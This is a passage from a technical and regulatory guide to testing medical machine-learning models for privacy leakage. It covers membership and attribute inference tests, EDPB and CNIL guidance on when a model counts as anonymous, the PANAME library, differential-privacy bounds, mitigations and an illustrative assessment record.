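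| 200,000 | 19.3 points | 0.33 points | 2.6 points |

With ten times as much data, the advantage in approximate recovery fell by a factor of 4.5, somewhat more than the factor of 3.2 expected from a square-root law. Exact recovery was negligible throughout. More data does not necessarily reduce what can be inferred about the population from the model, and could make those inferences more accurate. The same applies to the representation attack.

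Training for more **epochs** can similarly widen the gap between members and non-members in a missing-field attack by increasing overfitting, but it makes little difference to the representation attack.

**Architecture** had no clear effect on the representation attack across the five networks in *ML-Doctor*. Access to the parameters mattered more for missing fields, at least when the attacker had little data. In the census model, regularisation with DP unexpectedly raised the average correlation between race and the ten most informative units from 0.29 to 0.38, and the white-box attack became slightly more accurate.

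**The data split** determines whether the assessor can tell the two sources of risk apart. The assessor can reuse the random held-out group from the membership test, because the attack's success on those patients shows what the model reveals about people it never trained on. The assessor can also run the attack for a single patient on shadow models trained with and without that patient's record.

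### A 72% hit rate against a 70% baseline

Suppose 30% of the patients in the treatment service smoke. The assessor attacks 8,000 of the training patients and trains the imputation model on the other 24,000. Imputation correctly infers whether the patient smokes for about 70% of the 8,000, and the attack does so for about 72%, a difference of 160 patients.

An attacker can reach 70% accuracy by answering "non-smoker" every time, which identifies no smokers. If the imputation model does this, the attack could reach 72% by naming 400 patients as smokers and being right about 280. Compared with the imputation model, it gains 280 correct answers and loses 120. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. More importantly, 70% of the patients the attack names are smokers, compared with 30% of all patients, so even a two-point gain may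 mean the attacker has inferred with some confidence that 280 people smoke.

For a fair comparison, the assessor should also use imputation to pick the 400 patients most likely to smoke. If 270 of them do, the target model has given the attacker almost no advantage. If only 180 do, the target model has helped the attacker find 100 more smokers. A real outsider would have far fewer than 24,000 records, so the assessor should repeat the comparison with imputation models trained on 500 and 50 records.

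The assessor then attacks the 8,000 held-out patients. Suppose 276 of the top 400 are smokers, almost the same as the 280 among the training patients. There is then no evidence that training on a patient's record helped the attack, although with 400 patients in each group the test could miss a difference of about six percentage points. Training for fewer epochs would probably not help, and the developer would have to consider removing the smoking field or returning only the recommended treatment. If only 180 of the top 400 held-out patients smoke, the attack's extra success on training patients depends on membership, and more data or stronger regularisation should reduce it.

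The result applies only to these patients, this field and this attack. It does not mean that the model exposes 72% of patients. The assessor should repeat the test on retrained models, as with the membership test, before relying on a difference of two points.

The letter service needs a different version of this test because letters have no fixed fields. The assessor can take a sentence that states a diagnosis, replace the diagnosis with each plausible alternative, and record which version the model assigns the highest probability. The baseline is a model fine-tuned in the same way on other patients' letters, so it has learned the hospital's usual phrasing and common diagnoses but has not been trained on the letter being tested. Using the base model as the baseline would overstate the fine-tuned model's gain, because the base model has not learned these local patterns.

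## Deciding on release, recording the assessment and testing again

Whether the developer can release the image service depends only partly on the attack results. The training data are health records, so in the EU the decision also depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If the trained model is anonymous, the GDPR places no duties on the developer or the clinics for the model itself, although the scans that clinics submit remain personal data. If the model still holds personal data, the GDPR duties continue after training ends.

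### When a model counts as anonymous

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

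The likelihood has to be insignificant for any person in the data, so a low average over 32,000 patients is a weak argument for anonymity when a few unusual scans may be far more exposed. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, including by people who were never meant to have it. A black-box test of the image service would therefore not be enough, even though clinics can only send queries. Authorities may still expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of a public one.

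Evidence that a model is anonymous can come from its design and from attacks on it. The EDPB asks whether the developer limited the personal data it used, reduced overfitting through regularisation and applied techniques such as DP. It lists membership and attribute inference among the attacks to try, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The developer must also document its threat model, the test results, and who ran the tests, when and how. If the authority cannot confirm the claim of anonymity from this material, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

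A model that fails the test can still be lawful, but the developer needs a legal basis for running it and must inform patients, respect their rights and keep the model secure. Health data also need an exception from the GDPR's general ban on processing them, and the opinion does not analyse that exception. The developer has an incentive to claim anonymity too readily, because the EDPB accepts that unlawful training should not affect the later use of a truly anonymous model.

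### CNIL's indicators and the order of attacks

CNIL, the French data protection authority, turned the opinion into a procedure for model providers. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), published in English in January 2026, gives a set of indicators that a model may hold personal data. They include:

- identifying details, rare records or duplicates in the training data;
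- many parameters relative to the amount of data;
- overfitting;
- fine-tuning on personal data;
- training without a guarantee such as DP;
- published attacks that succeeded on similar models.

Sometimes one indicator is enough to require attack tests, and a test may still be needed when none are present. The image service has about 350 parameters per training image, was fine-tuned on patients' scans and has no DP guarantee, so the developer has to test it. The parameter count is the least informative of the three, because well-regularised networks with even more parameters per image leaked little.

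CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and then trying harder ones. In its example, which is close to the letter service, a hospital takes a language model pre-trained on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the pre-training set. The hospital can stop there and treat all the training data, including the reports, as easy to extract. Alternatively, it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are, since confidential medical data need stronger safeguards than text already on the web.

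This order saves compute when an early attack succeeds, but the failure of the first attack proves very little, as the comparison of the loss threshold with LiRA showed. A developer who wants to claim anonymity has to continue testing up to the strongest attack that someone could reasonably use.

Neither the EDPB's opinion nor CNIL's guidance sets a numerical pass mark, so no TPR or ε automatically makes a model anonymous. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), with a consultation that ran until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion on anonymisation that Opinion 28/2024 relies on. The draft treats anonymity as relative, so the same data can be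 personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A model might therefore be personal data for the developer, who holds the patient files, and anonymous for a clinic that can only query it. An assessor should check the final text for any numerical criterion before relying on an older assessment.

### PANAME

Small developers often lack the expertise to build these attacks from research code. In June 2025, CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to produce a common testing library. PEReN, the French government's digital regulation unit, leads development. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by the institute Inria provides scientific direction.

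In early 2026, CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI invited companies and public bodies to try the PANAME library (CNIL, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)*, 2026). They released the first version as open source on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, 2026). About thirty companies had tested it by then, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library covers membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction, with black-box or white-box access. It connects to the model, sets up the data, runs the attacks, calculates the risk and produces a report.

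The partners caution that an audit that finds no leakage does not rule it out. The result depends heavily on what the developer supplies. The application form for testers treated shadow models as optional, but an audit without them could miss most of the leakage that LiRA finds. The library also cannot check whether the developer split the data at random. For the image service, PANAME could standardise the report and the simpler attacks, but the developer should still supply its own held-out patient data and shadow models.

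### A floor from attacks and a ceiling from DP

An attack result is only a floor on leakage, and no number of failed attacks turns it into a ceiling. DP training works from the other side, because it limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a model with parameter ε,

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

where δ is a small failure probability, which the developer should set far below one in 32,000. The table leaves δ out. It also uses the matching limit on errors in the other direction, which only matters at ε = 8.

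| ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible PPV at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.1% |

Suppose, as before, that LiRA catches 0.7% of the image service's members at an FPR of 0.1%. The ratio of these rates is 7, so the training recipe cannot satisfy any ε below ln 7, or about 1.9. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers this figure to about 1.1. Without DP, there is no upper limit on ε. If the model were trained with ε = 2, an attack at the same FPR could catch a member with a probability of up to 0.74%, which is close to the measured rate. But that limit would hold for every patient, including the one with the most unusual scan, while the measured 0.7% is an average.

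At ε = 8 the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. A model trained at this setting may still leak much less in practice than the guarantee allows, but the evidence for that would again come from attacks.

The usual method of DP training changes each update:

1. Calculate separately, for each record in the batch, the parameter change that would reduce the loss on it.
2. Shrink any change that is longer than a fixed limit.
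3. Add up the changes, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the parameters and keep a running total of ε.

No record can then change the model by more than the limit, and the noise hides changes of that size. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, and Jayaraman and Evans's hospital model lost about a third of its accuracy under DP. Accuracy will probably fall most for rare conditions, because too few patients have them to outweigh the noise.

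Training only the last layer should reduce the accuracy lost to DP. Each parameter receives noise of the same typical size, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The noise is about 47 times as long for the 11.2 million parameters of the whole ResNet-18 as for the 5,130 of the last layer, while the limit on each patient's contribution stays the same. For full fine-tuning with DP, the developer would also have to freeze or replace ResNet-18's batch normalisation, because it mixes information from different patients before step 1.

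Applying DP to the fine-tuning records does not hide population patterns or protect the pre-training data. Two models trained on the same patients, each with ε = 2, can together reveal as much as one model with ε = 4. Programming errors can break the guarantee, so a DP model still needs an audit with canaries.

### What to change after a bad result

| Change | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
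| More patients | Halving the excess TPR takes about four times the data, or 128,000 patients | Patients with rare conditions gain least |
| Fewer epochs | Lower accuracy if the model is still improving | Records that the model memorises early |
| Stronger regularisation | Some accuracy, and augmentation can remove clinical detail | Unusual scans; no guarantee |
| Training only the last layer | Possibly weaker diagnosis, since ImageNet features may suit scans poorly | The layer can still memorise in a long run |
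| Less detailed outputs | Clinics lose the probabilities that help them to spot doubtful cases | The parameters leak as before, and some attacks need only the predicted class |
| DP training | Accuracy and longer training | Population patterns and pre-training data |

A high loss ratio suggests regularisation or fewer epochs, which are the easiest changes to make and may not reduce accuracy. When the average is already low but the canaries are badly exposed, these changes may not be enough, and only DP offers those patients a guarantee. Collecting more data rarely helps when time is short, and it exposes the new patients too.

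Trimming the outputs requires no retraining, and CNIL accepts that robust measures around a non-anonymous model can take the use of the whole system outside the GDPR. The developer must always attack the system to show this, and nobody must be able to recover the model through it. Even then, the model on the server remains personal data.

CNIL also suggests removing rare or outlying records before training. That may suit a shopping service, but in a clinical one the outliers are often patients with unusual presentations, and a model trained without them is likely to perform poorly on similar patients.

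Every change produces a new model, which needs its own test. If the developer tries ten versions and releases the one with the lowest TPR, its TPR will be low partly by luck. The developer should report all ten results and confirm the chosen one by retraining with the same recipe and testing again.

### The completed record

The authorities set no pass mark, so the developer has to choose one, preferably before seeing any results. The record below is an example with invented results. Its 1% limit is the developer's choice and has no legal standing.

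| Item | Image service, illustrative record |
|---|---|
| Release model | ResNet-18 from ImageNet, all layers fine-tuned for 10 epochs; 25% dropout, weight decay 0.05, CutMix |
| Data | 40,000 patients, one image each; 32,000 members and 8,000 non-members, split at random before training |
| Access | Registered clinics, 1,000 queries a day, all ten probabilities |
| Rule set in advance | Release if TPR at 0.1% FPR is below 1% in every retrained copy; claim anonymity only if canaries and white-box attacks also show nothing |
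| Accuracy | 96.5% on training images, 95.0% on held-out images |
| Loss | 0.150 training, 0.186 test; ratio 1.24 |
| Split check without the model | AUC 0.503 |
| Main attack | LiRA, 256 matched shadow models, thresholds from the shadow models |
| Main result | 224 of 32,000 members flagged (0.7%) and 8 of 8,000 non-members (0.1%; interval 0.04% to 0.20%) |
| PPV | 7% at a base rate of 1%, 44% at 10%, 88% at 50% |
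| Retrained copies | Five seeds, TPR 0.6% to 0.9% |
| Overfitted control | TPR 31% at 1% FPR, so the attack works |
| Mislabelled canaries | TPR 9% at 0.1% FPR; PPV 91% at a base rate of 10% |
| Attribute test | Sex read from representations: 81% right on training and held-out scans, 78% with the original ImageNet network |
| Size correction | None for the main result. An earlier half-split test gave 0.9%, which corrects to 0.73% |
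| Alternative tested | Last layer only, with DP at ε = 2: accuracy 90.1% |
| Not tested | White-box membership attacks; FPRs below 0.1%; ImageNet's own members |
| Decision | Release to registered clinics as a model that holds personal data, with no claim of anonymity |
| Next test | In 12 months, or earlier if anything in this record changes |

The main result passes the developer's rule, but the legal status depends on the canary results. These suggest that an attacker could identify the most unusual patients with some confidence, which makes it hard to argue that the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person. The developer kept the more accurate model over the DP version, which would have misdiagnosed about five more patients in every hundred. If all ten classes had been psychiatric diagnoses, a developer might reasonably have chosen the DP version.

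In the attribute test, fine-tuning made sex slightly easier to infer from anyone's scan, but no easier for patients in the training set than for other patients.

### When to test again

CNIL recommends that providers regularly check whether their analysis still holds as attacks improve, but it doesn't say how often. Some events should trigger a test immediately, and how much the assessor has to repeat depends on what changed.

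Retraining on the same patients with the same settings produces a model that exposes a partly different set of patients. The assessor can reuse the 256 shadow models, so testing the new model requires little more than querying it.

**New data** requires new shadow models, and a random share of the new patients has to join the held-out group. If the developer added 10,000 scans from 2027 to the training set and kept only the old non-members, an attack could partly separate members from non-members by scan date. Patients already in the held-out group should stay there.

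A new base model or a change of architecture makes the old results irrelevant. The assessor has to repeat the whole assessment, including the questions to the supplier about pre-training data.

Wider access also requires a new test, even when the model stays the same. Installing the service on clinics' computers gives the clinics the model's parameters, so the white-box attacks in the "not tested" row become necessary. Training a second model on the same patients' data requires testing both models together.

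A stronger attack can overturn a result even if the developer changes nothing. A CIFAR-10 model that looked safe against a loss-threshold attack in 2020 would have failed against LiRA after 2021. The developer should keep the exact release checkpoint, the list of members and the shadow models, because the assessor needs them to repeat a test. All three are as sensitive as the patient files. For the PANAME trials, CNIL required testers to limit access, work in a secure environment, log what they did and not use the results to make decisions about individuals. These rules are sensible for any assessment.

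The last trigger is an actual leak. If someone extracts personal data from the model, CNIL expects the provider to close the vulnerability and find out whether anyone has exploited it. If the extraction amounts to a data breach that puts people at risk, the provider must notify CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high it must also tell the people affected. A provider with a sound, documented analysis may escape liability if an unforeseeable advance in attacks caused the leak, but CNIL can still order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.
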